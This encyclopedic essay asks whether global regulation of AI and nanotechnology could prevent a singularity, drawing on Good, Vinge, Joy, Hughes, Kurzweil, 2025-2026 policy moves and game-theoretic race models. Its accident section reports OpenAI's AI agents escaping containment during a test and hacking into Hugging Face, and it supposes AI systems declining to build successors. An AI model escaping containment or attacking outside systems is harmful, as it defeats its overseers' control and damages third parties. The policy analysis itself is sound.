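# Whether global regulation of advanced AI and nanotechnology could prevent a technological singularity

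## What a singularity is and what preventing one would mean

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which intelligence greater than human drives technical progress, and people can no longer predict or control where it goes. The usual candidate is superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all, or nearly all, cognitive tasks. Some people expect governments to restrict advanced AI, human-like robots and nanotechnology before a singularity happens. Others think no such restriction could be effective across borders. Some of the disagreement arises because people on both sides use "singularity" and "prevent" in several senses.

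The statistician Irving John Good proposed a mechanism for the singularity. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) begins with the claim that human survival depends on building an "ultraintelligent machine" early. Good defined this, in a passage that Vinge (1993) quotes at length in *Technological Singularity*, as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

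The word "singularity" itself comes from a conversation that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled, in which John von Neumann spoke of ever-accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge adopted the word but narrowed its meaning. He thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to a singularity. Without it, in his view, fast progress would only bring a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. By this definition, a world could have household robots and molecular nanotechnology (hypothetical machines that build products atom by atom) without having had a singularity, as long as no mind in it was much above the human level.

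Vinge saw four routes to such a mind:

1. Computers become superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
3. Interfaces between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biology finds ways to improve the human intellect.

A ban on AI research covers the first route and perhaps part of the second. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence would probably be easier than building AI from scratch, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in people. That guess now looks wrong, since AI has advanced much further than the other routes, but permanently preventing a singularity would still require dealing with all four. None of them requires a humanoid robot. The robots Good (1962) imagined in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* were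 low-grade devices that the main machines had designed, with "brains" probably housed in the main machines.

Predicted dates have been the weak part of this literature. Good guessed 1978. Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not ended.

### How an intelligence explosion would run

The idea is older than the famous definition. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that a good enough machine could start designing a better one, and that the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race. Good's 1962 essay set out the steps. People would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times as much to build one with that of a baby, and a little more to build a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to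 design a larger and far more economical machine. Good used "explosive" to mean progress far faster than any science had ever seen.

In the present-day version, a company trains a language model that can do a useful part of AI research, such as writing code and running experiments. It runs thousands of copies, and the research goes faster. The results go into the next model, which can do a larger part of the research and do it better. If this continues, a model eventually does the research without human researchers. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for that last stage, where a system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The loop can start well before then, because it needs systems roughly as good as the people who now do the work, not superintelligence.

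Whether the total gain from the loop is limited depends on how much each round of improvement contributes to the next. Suppose each round makes possible a further round *r* times as large. If *r* stays at 0.5, the total gain is twice the first round's gain. If it stays at 0.9, the total is ten times the first. If it stays at 1 or above, the total has no limit in the model. In reality *r* would change. It could start above 1 and then fall below it as the easy discoveries run out, producing a burst followed by a plateau. A plateau well above human ability would still be a singularity in Vinge's sense, so an eventual slowdown would not rule one out.

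Bottlenecks also matter because, by Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI did nine tenths of the research instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old speed, research would go only ten times faster. This has already happened on a small scale at Anthropic, where human review became the slow step once Claude was producing most of the code. Chips and electricity could also become bottlenecks. Vinge wrote in 1993 that people in a world without a singularity would see something similar, with hardware no longer improving because nobody had managed to automate the design work.

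In late 2026 people are still involved in AI development but do a shrinking share of the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, measures how much of the company's AI research and development its own AI carries out, on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" is the second-highest level, at which the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. No measured area had reached full autonomy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as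 before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for very roughly 80% of the speed-up. Staff still used the models mainly as assistants. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that finding.

So the first part of Good's loop exists and has a measured effect. Its value of *r* is unknown and hard for outsiders to estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that it may be difficult to detect or rule out an extreme intelligence explosion in advance. A government that waits for proof might therefore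 get it too late to act on it.

### Training compute, chips and algorithmic progress

Most proposals to restrict AI target the computing that goes into it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It equals the number of chips multiplied by the operations each chip can do per second, the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and the training time in seconds. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% of that speed for a hundred days, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations.

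The chips used to train AI models do enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel. They are physical, expensive and use a lot of power, which makes them easier to count than ideas or researchers. The same chips also run models after training. A limit on training alone would therefore let a company run as many copies of its existing models as its chips allow, including copies that do AI research.

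Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. The essay *Biological Anchors* describes a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation a human brain does and how much training a machine would need to match it with 2020 methods, then adjusted the training figure because future methods would use computing power more efficiently. Such gains are a large problem for a law that limits training compute. If methods became twice as efficient every year, a training run of fixed size would after five years achieve what initially took 32 times as much compute.

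Training compute, the quantity regulators favour, does not fully track the feedback loop. Infobae reports that METR was confident Anthropic's speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. Chips still set a limit because experiments need them too, but some AI research reduces the number needed.

### Preventing, delaying and steering

Preventing a singularity for good means ensuring that no superhuman intelligence ever takes over technical progress, by any route, in any country. Delaying one means making it come later than it otherwise would. Steering one means accepting that it will probably come and trying to shape who controls it, what aims the machines have and how ready everyone else is. A treaty that held for fifteen years and then collapsed would have failed completely as prevention but might have succeeded as delay. Its effect on steering would depend on how people had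 used the fifteen years.

Public argument often confuses preventing a singularity with delaying or steering it, partly because the same people and institutions are involved in all three. Good wanted a single ultraintelligent machine under United Nations control, because he feared that several machines would come into conflict. The purpose of this global regulation was to reach the intelligence explosion safely. Vinge held that no ban could stop the singularity, but he wrote in the same essay that people can still set its "initial conditions" and make a less hostile outcome more likely. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI, so that society and alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) can keep up. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, which Ghaffary, in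 *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports alongside similar appeals from other company leaders. Both proposals would delay AI in order to steer it, and support for such a pause is poor evidence of support for a permanent ban.

The aims can also conflict. If Good was right that survival depends on having the machine early, every year of delay adds to the danger. A slowdown that only careful developers observe lets careless ones take the lead, which makes steering harder. Anthropic gives this as its reason for wanting other developers to stop verifiably before it would do so.

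Relinquishment, moratoriums and licensing are legal means that loosely match the aims of prevention, delay and steering, respectively. Relinquishment is the computer scientist Bill Joy's word for giving up the pursuit of certain technologies and the knowledge behind them. A moratorium is a halt meant to end on a set date or when some condition is met, such as proof that the next system is safe. Licensing lets work continue, but each developer needs permission from an authority that can attach conditions or refuse. The match is loose because a moratorium with a condition that can never be met amounts to relinquishment, and a licensing authority that rejects every application above a certain size is imposing a ban.

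### The argument for prevention

Written out, the claim that global regulation could prevent a singularity rests on seven premises:

1. Governments see the danger in time and want to act on it.
2. Rival states and companies join the restriction instead of racing.
3. A law can name its target, which means telling the work that leads to superintelligence apart from the AI that people want to keep.
4. Other parties can detect breaches.
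5. Breaches stay detectable as chips improve and methods need less compute.
6. Someone can stop a breach once it is known, even when a powerful state is behind it.
7. All of this lasts for as long as a singularity remains possible.

Permanent prevention requires all seven premises to hold. A singularity has to happen only once, so a single project that escapes notice or can't be stopped is enough to make prevention fail. Even if each premise is likely to hold, all seven together may not be. If each had a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all seven would hold 48% of the time. At 80% each, the figure is 21%. These numbers are only illustrations, and the condition matters because one premise coming true can make the next more likely. A frightening accident that persuaded one government to act would probably persuade its rivals too, so someone who starts out at even odds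 on the second premise may put it much higher once the first has come true.

A singularity might also fail to happen because it was never possible, or because *r* drops below 1 early and stays there. Regulation would then appear to have worked without having prevented anything.

Delaying a singularity requires only weaker versions of these premises. The states with the chips and the talent must join, but the rest can stay out for a while. The law can use a crude measure such as a compute threshold, a legal limit on training compute, and can forbid some harmless work along with the dangerous, because the loss is temporary. Inspectors have to catch large projects for some years, and a small one that they miss shortens the delay without ending it. Enforcement that only slows violators is still useful. The last premise has to hold only for as long as the pause lasts.

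Even the weaker versions would require a lot. In Anthropic's account, a meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. It would also need rules for what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued while the others waited could take the lead.

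## The argument that governments will step in first

The argument for prevention depends first on governments seeing the danger in time and wanting to act on it. The writers usually cited in support were mostly pleading with governments to act rather than predicting that they would. Government behaviour since 2025 also provides some evidence to compare with the theory.

### Joy's call for relinquishment

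The best-known plea is *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in *Wired*. Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines, because all three could produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, an engineered germ or a nanoscale machine might make copies that make further copies. With enough raw material, something that doubled every hour would number about a billion after thirty hours. A laboratory accident, or one person with a grudge, could then do enormous damage.

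Joy also expected these technologies to be within reach of small groups. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to be large. He thought the new technologies would need no large facilities or rare materials, only knowledge, so his relinquishment extends to knowledge too. He rejected defences before settling on relinquishment. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere that would destroy runaway replicators, but Joy feared that it would attack the biosphere itself.

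Joy's evidence that governments can give something up was the United States' unilateral and unconditional decision to abandon biological weapons. The decision was self-interested. The weapons would take enormous effort to create, and hostile states or terrorists could then easily copy them, so the country was safer not developing them. This is the most useful part of the essay for the first premise, because it gives a leading power a selfish motive to stop. But the motive is strong only when a technology is easy to copy and its owner can do without it. AI may meet the first condition, since anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it, but it clearly fails the second. Joy recognized this problem, noting that companies were developing these technologies for sale, and he expected strong resistance to the inspections that relinquishment would need.

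Self-replication is also a poor guide to the danger from AI. Joy feared runaway copying in the physical world, but thought that inside a computer network it was at worst a nuisance. Good's feedback loop needs no physical copying and could run inside a few buildings. Those buildings are large and expensive, contrary to what Joy expected of the new technologies. In this respect the most advanced AI is closer to nuclear weapons than to the small-scale threats he described, which should make it easier to restrict than he feared.

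Joy wrote that "we aren't trying yet" and that the last chance to take control was approaching fast. He did not claim that governments were about to act.

### Public resistance and "motivational defeaters"

Leon Fuerth, a former national security adviser to Vice President Al Gore, came closer to a prediction. At a 2002 conference of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, he told the other speakers that they were talking as if government were not part of their lives. Kurzweil quotes him in *The Singularity Is Near* as saying that most Americans would not "simply sit still while some elite strips off their personalities and uploads themselves" into a paradise in cyberspace.

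People have since used the remark more broadly than its wording allows. A 2005 mailing-list post, *RE: Kurzweil reviewed in the Wall Street Journal*, took it to mean that Americans would not sit still for the AI revolution in general, and found it encouraging that people in powerful positions thought so. Fuerth was speaking more narrowly about resentment of a privileged few who leave everyone else behind by copying their minds into computers. He forecast "vehement debate" but did not predict who would win it. Kurzweil answered that such technologies soon become cheap enough for everybody. That would remove the resentment, but not a fear of losing control to machines, which rich and poor can share.

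The philosopher David Chalmers includes government action in his analysis of the singularity. He argues that an intelligence explosion needs a capacity that amplifies itself, such as the ability to design AI. That capacity has to go along with others that matter, such as the ability to do science or wage war, and somebody has to use it. Chalmers calls anything that prevents its use a defeater. Situational defeaters are circumstances such as a global war or an energy shortage. Motivational defeaters are cases in which people have the capacity but are disinclined to use it, or others stop them by legal, financial or military means.

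Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are more likely than other obstacles to stop an intelligence explosion, but that does not make them probable. He finds it far from obvious that there will be any defeaters at all, and doubts that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. Some of his motivational defeaters also do not involve governments. AI systems somewhat above the human level might decline to build successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they concluded that successors were not in their interest. That would prevent a singularity without a treaty, but someone would first have to build such systems and get their motives right.

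### Hughes's global regulator

James Hughes, a public policy scholar at Trinity College in Connecticut, accepts Joy's fears but rejects his remedy in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007). He agrees that engineered plagues, self-replicating nanomachines and self-willed AI could each be catastrophic. Some of this is speculative, but he argues that even a slight chance of so large a disaster deserves a serious response.

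He then gives three reasons why bans can't be that response. First, the technologies have both peaceful and destructive uses, and he finds no case in which governments completely prohibited such a technology. For nuclear power, they instead set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to promote safe use and discourage weapons. Second, countries that keep a ban still need to do research to defend themselves against countries that break it. After the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union and several other signatories secretly expanded their germ-weapons programmes. Third, nature is dangerous too. New technologies might protect people from pandemics, famine or asteroids, so over several decades giving them up could be riskier than developing them.

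If bans are hopeless, the obvious alternative is for scientists, companies or individual states to regulate themselves. Hughes welcomes that as a way to buy time but thinks it inadequate, because the threats cross borders. Existing international agreements don't fill the gap either. The United Nations could not make Iraq, Iran or North Korea cooperate with inspectors, and the United States and Russia never accepted inspections of their own nuclear sites "anytime, anywhere". The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors at all, and the United States pulled out of talks on adding them in 2001. (Hughes writes that it withdrew from the convention itself, which is wrong: it is still a party.)

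Hughes used these failures to work out what a regulator would need. Treaties would have to create agencies capable of surveillance and verification within countries and across borders. A proven breach would trigger penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. Monitoring would be more invasive than anything the IAEA attempted, because a dangerous biology or nanotechnology laboratory can be very small. For AI, Hughes thought the concept of a "facility" was completely irrelevant, and he proposed monitoring the world's computer networks with a system modelled on the groups that hunt computer viruses. Public money would fund defensive research that has no commercial market, and all these measures would have to be in place before the threats emerged.

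Hughes makes a much better case that such a regulator is necessary than that it is possible. To argue that it is possible, he points out that political common sense is often wrong, and that hardly anyone expected the Soviet Union to collapse when it did. That is true, but it supports any unlikely political change equally well, including the relinquishment he calls quixotic. His regulator has one advantage over a ban because it lets countries keep the technology's benefits. By his account, unwillingness to give up those benefits has been the largest obstacle to control. The second largest is that states and companies refuse to open their laboratories, and his plan makes this obstacle worse because it is more intrusive than any earlier regime.

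Hughes wanted these technologies to spread safely and fairly, and was not trying to prevent a singularity. To prevent one, his regulator would have to enforce the kind of ban he considered unworkable.

### Support and opposition in 2025 and 2026

Private calls for an international limit came first. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, as MLex reported in *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* described the letter as the latest in a series of such appeals over several years, and a pause by the United States and China as unlikely.

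A more drastic statement followed on 22 October, reported in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, organised it. The signatories want to ban the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. They include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. By mid-2026 the institute listed 134,015 signatures.

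The coalition is unusually wide, partly because people can read the sentence in different ways. Because it sets conditions for lifting the prohibition, it is a moratorium. Yet the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Russell and reports a US poll that the institute released with the statement. In the poll, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation.

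These figures fit Fuerth's expectation that the public would object, but they come from a campaign's own poll, and the campaign overstated them. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The 5% figure can't support that, because a person can dislike unregulated development and still want the United States to build superintelligence before China. Respondents also gave up nothing by agreeing with the pollster, so the poll doesn't show whether they would accept slower growth, or change their vote, to get a ban.

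Governments took up the subject seriously in September 2026, at the opening of the UN General Assembly. On the 21st, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders backed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and Singapore. Most reports say 22 countries, although one of the leaders is the president of the European Commission. Four days later, Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reported 26 countries.

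The leaders want AI companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. Their boldest proposal is for UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Stubb himself prefers something like the IAEA, which is close to what Hughes wanted, but without the sanctions and military force.

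The text is not binding, as the Hindustan Times points out, and it creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. It also does not ask for a slowdown or a pause, according to enikos.gr's *AI*, a Greek report that draws on Politico. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* names the dangers as biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous killer robots. These are reasons to regulate AI, but a government could deal with all of them and still allow an intelligence explosion. France, Italy, Poland and Britain were missing from the first list. The United States and China were also missing, which matters far more because they lead the world in AI.

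António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, went further than the declaration on 22 September, when he used his farewell address to world leaders to call for "responsible pacing" of AI. The same day, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Responding for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed such calls but said countries needed to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt recursive self-improvement. Of these demands, only the halt to recursive self-improvement is aimed directly at Good's loop.

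A few legislators have proposed banning superintelligence. Alex Sobel, a British member of Parliament, introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 that would prohibit it in Britain and require the country to seek an international agreement against it. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation with the same two aims. The source for both is *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, an opinion piece by Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, which lobbies for such laws in both countries. Miotti calls Sobel's bill the first of its kind in the world and says it has cross-party support.

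More than 70 British parliamentarians also called on the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt ControlAI's bill. The government had not taken it up, and British bills seldom become law without government backing. The US Congress is even less committed to legislation that has only been announced.

Miotti proposes a coalition of strong countries instead of a global regulator. Its members would ban superintelligence at home, sign bilateral agreements and deter everyone else, using the West's hold over advanced chips. Politicians who distrust the UN may find this easier to accept. Miotti also rejects the "pacing" that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for, because he thinks reaching superintelligence more slowly does nothing about the threat. A government could therefore do what the companies ask without doing anything he considers useful.

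If Miotti is right that Sobel's bill was the first against superintelligence, no country had such a statute before September 2026. Neither the declaration nor the month's most important meeting created one.

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Washington in the same week as the UN speeches. They set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a general term for AI because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, so the name isn't evidence that the two governments are negotiating about machines that surpass people. An incident channel can stop an accident from turning into a military crisis, but it doesn't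 limit what either country builds.

Xi said that AI development must always remain under human control, which is close to the language of the declaration that China did not sign. According to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. After the summit, he told reporters that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress. These two accounts of China's position are unlikely to both be true, and Xi's remarks are too general to show which is more accurate. China may be willing to discuss limits, but a country can call for human control and still build AI as fast as possible.

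The American position is much clearer. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump says the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" because it leads China by at least a year. Some weeks earlier, he had asked American AI companies not to slow down. The administration is divided, since Vice President J.D. Vance has told companies to stop if they are building Frankenstein, but the president's view decides whether the country negotiates. Chalmers heard similar reasoning years earlier, when he discussed the singularity with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. Their consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent it, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to get there first.

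In late 2026, about two dozen governments see some danger and want testing and common standards. That is a real change from 2007, when Hughes was writing about an idea with almost no official backers. It still falls well short of the first premise, even the weaker form needed for a delay, because the government with the most advanced AI companies says it does not want to act. The current president or a new one could reverse that position, so it is weak evidence about policy in the 2030s.

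### Too early or too late

Another objection is that governments may not act in time. Early on, nobody can show that a technology is dangerous, so a ban looks absurd. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, has compared such a ban to banning jet engines in 1920, almost two decades before the first jet aircraft flew, when regulators would not have known what to forbid. By the time there is evidence of danger, companies and armies depend on the technology, and the people who profit from it have the money to fight a ban. Students of technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma, after the British academic David Collingridge.

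The jet engine comparison illustrates how hard it is to write rules for machines that don't exist, but it is weaker as an argument for waiting. Engineers made jets safe partly by studying crashes that each killed a limited number of people, and nobody could study a disaster that left no survivors. This reply will persuade only people who already give such a disaster a serious probability, which LeCun does not. AI is also past its 1920 stage. METR has already measured the feedback loop at work inside Anthropic, though nobody can tell from the measurement where the loop leads.

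Campaigners try to avoid the late half of the dilemma by targeting only superintelligence, which no hospital or army depends on yet. Miotti says his draft bill would leave AI for defence, science and industry untouched. But the narrower target makes the early half worse, because nobody has seen a superintelligence. It also does not fully avoid entrenchment, because the companies that would build superintelligence already sell today's AI and may get there by improving the same products.

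Governments could also agree now on what they will do if AI systems reach a given level of capability, while the burden of acting is hypothetical and no country is sure who will be ahead. The capability thresholds in the September declaration are a step toward such an agreement. They would help only if governments set them well before anyone reached them and had a response ready. So far, the leaders have proposed only that governments convene.

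The more common reply to the timing objection is that governments will act after a visible accident. One happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped containment during a test the company was running and hacked into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. The risk of such an attack no longer had to be argued from theory.

The attack had political effects within weeks. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and the leaders behind the declaration cited the attack as a reason for it. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council alongside Altman and Amodei. The attack clearly helped move AI up the agenda, but Miotti gives Jacob Coxon more credit for alerting lawmakers. Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned with the warning that people building superintelligence believe it could kill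 everyone by the end of the decade. The British parliamentarians wrote to the prime minister three days later.

The break-in did not lead to a restriction. The leaders who cited it asked for mandatory tests before release, but it had happened during a test. Independent evaluators might have noticed the weak containment, but a rule about releasing models would not by itself have kept the agents in. Accidents tend to draw attention to whatever went wrong most recently, in this case computer security. Stopping an intelligence explosion would mean restricting AI research inside the companies, including research in which nothing has visibly gone wrong.

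One incident can't show how governments would respond to a worse one. If AI agents had shut down a power grid and people had died, Trump might have found it much harder to refuse. But waiting for a bigger accident works only if it is large enough to persuade the American and Chinese governments, small enough to survive, and early enough to leave time for a treaty. A fast intelligence explosion might not produce such an accident. Joy thought that a society that did the right thing "only at last" might lose the chance to do it at all, and for the same reason Hughes wanted his regulator in place before the threats emerged.

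## The argument that competition defeats any ban

If every major power reasons as Chalmers's audience at West Point did, rivals will race instead of accepting a restriction, and the second premise of the argument for prevention fails. Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known versions of the argument that competition defeats any ban. Game theorists have since worked out when it holds.

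### Vinge's claim that someone else will get there first

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law or custom against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less capable than a machine without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous design.

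The argument works for a ban in one country, because companies and governments elsewhere can carry on. It works less clearly in the case Vinge chose, where every government is afraid. If they all enforce the ban, "someone else" has to be a government that cheats or a private group that hides, and Vinge doesn't show that either could finish the work in secret. A government that expects superintelligence to destroy it also gains nothing by being first.

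Vinge has a reply to that last point, because he was writing about "every advance in automation" and not only the final one. A better coding assistant is profitable, and so is the one after it. Nobody knows which improvement will be the last safe one, so a government could fear where the process leads and still want the next improvement. A ban would therefore have to stop the process while the next improvement still looked worth making.

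Later writers have been more specific about who "someone else" is. Thomas Knapp, a libertarian columnist, argues in The Garrison Center's *Regulatory Capture Won't Stop the Singularity* that some regimes would openly ignore a global rule, others would secretly evade it, and the most successful evaders would benefit most from AI. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, argues that the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody in China obeyed the limits, and that China gains if everyone else slows down because it is behind in both models and hardware. But a country that is behind also has a reason to want a real halt, since it would probably lose the race.

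### Kurzweil's reply to people who expect regulation

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil answered critics who thought that regulation would slow or stop technical progress. He wrote that extensive regulation had had "no measurable effect" on the trends in his book, such as the exponential growth of computing. A Fight Aging! blog post from the same year, *Regulation, Government, "The Singularity is Near"*, quotes his conclusion that "short of a worldwide totalitarian state" the economic and other forces behind technical progress will only grow.

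Kurzweil's main example was stem cells. The US government was restricting its funding of embryonic stem cell research, and he thought the controversy had only sped up work on alternatives, such as turning skin cells directly into other types of cell. Embryonic research continued too, with a new centre at Harvard and a $3 billion bond issue in California. He also mentioned genetically modified crops, which had spread despite opposition, and internet telephony, which was avoiding the rules for telephone companies.

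The claim about "no measurable effect" is weak evidence that a ban would fail. Governments in those decades regulated drugs, pollution and telephone networks, but hardly any tried to slow computing down, so we can learn little from the trend about what would happen if they did. Kurzweil also had no unregulated world to compare with ours, so he couldn't know whether progress would have been faster without the rules.

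Governments have since tried to slow AI, at least in other countries. The United States restricts Chinese access to advanced AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, from November 2026, says that the Chinese company Zhipu AI has reportedly delayed releases because it can get fewer of these chips, and that the chip rules and new obstacles to copying American models could widen China's lag from between three and six months to about nine. This looks like a measurable effect of regulation, though on one competitor rather than the whole field.

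In the stem-cell example, one government declined to pay for one method. Other funders could still pay for it, and the goal of growing replacement tissue remained legal. Anyone who found another route could publish it, patent it and sell treatments. A ban on superintelligence would forbid the goal itself, so a company that discovered a new route could not legally sell the result.

The restricted research on embryonic stem cells also contributed to the alternative. When the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka turned ordinary mouse cells into stem cells in 2006, he chose his candidate genes largely from what biologists had learned about embryonic stem cells. A ban on the whole field might have prevented the alternative too. The example is therefore a better warning about laws that restrict one means of building AI than about a ban on all AI research. A limit on training compute, for instance,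 gives researchers a reason to look for methods that need less of it.

Kurzweil supported the claim about a totalitarian state by saying that technology advances on thousands of fronts. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could stop technology in general, but stopping one line of work is a smaller task, however much freedom it would take away.

The Fight Aging! post, by a libertarian who took the book seriously, questioned an assumption that Vinge's argument also needs. Kurzweil seemed to treat the incentives behind research like gel in a packet, which flows elsewhere when squeezed. The post expressed doubt that the world's total incentive or freedom to do research is constant. If it isn't, a restriction in one country can reduce the total rather than just shift it elsewhere.

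### When breaking a halt pays

Suppose two rival states have both stopped. Let *R* be the value to each of the mutual halt, *B* the gain from winning alone, *L* the loss in a catastrophe, and *p* the chance, as a state's leaders see it, that racing ends in catastrophe. A state that breaks the halt can expect (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*. Breaking it does not pay if this is no more than *R*, or in other words if

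*p* ≥ (*B* − *R*) / (*B* + *L*).

With illustrative values of *B* = 10, *R* = 4 and *L* = 50, the threshold is 6/60, or 10%. If the two states shared the benefits of safer AI and *R* rose to 8, the threshold would fall to about 3%. If instead a catastrophe were ten times as bad, it would fall to about 1%. Vinge's argument therefore fails between two states if both put the probability of catastrophe above the threshold and each expects the other to keep the halt.

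That last condition is hard to meet. Suppose both states put *p* at 20%, whether one of them races or both do. Suppose also that a rival's victory costs the loser 10 and that two racers have equal chances of winning. One state's expected results are then:

| | Rival halts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State halts** | 4 | −18 |
| **State races** | −2 | −10 |

Each state does best by doing what its rival does, though both states would much prefer a mutual halt. Mutual halting and mutual racing can each persist because neither state gains by changing course alone, which makes both outcomes Nash equilibria. With these figures, a state should halt only if it is at least 57% sure that its rival will too.

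Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma. They argue that it describes a race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Their argument depends on racing being extremely dangerous, either because people lose control of the machines or because the great powers go to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, so *p* should include the risk of war as well as laboratory accidents. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a fuller model, in which the state with the larger lead is more likely to win, to calculate the costs at which restraint is in each state's own interest.

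*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes to the much gloomier conclusion that the size of a possible AI disaster has no effect on a country's decision to race. The paper compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that waits survives, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. To justify a strike with a 10% chance of disarming the enemy, the prize would have to be worth at least nine times the loss from failure. In the AI race, according to the paper, a country that waits faces the same risk of catastrophe as one that doesn't.

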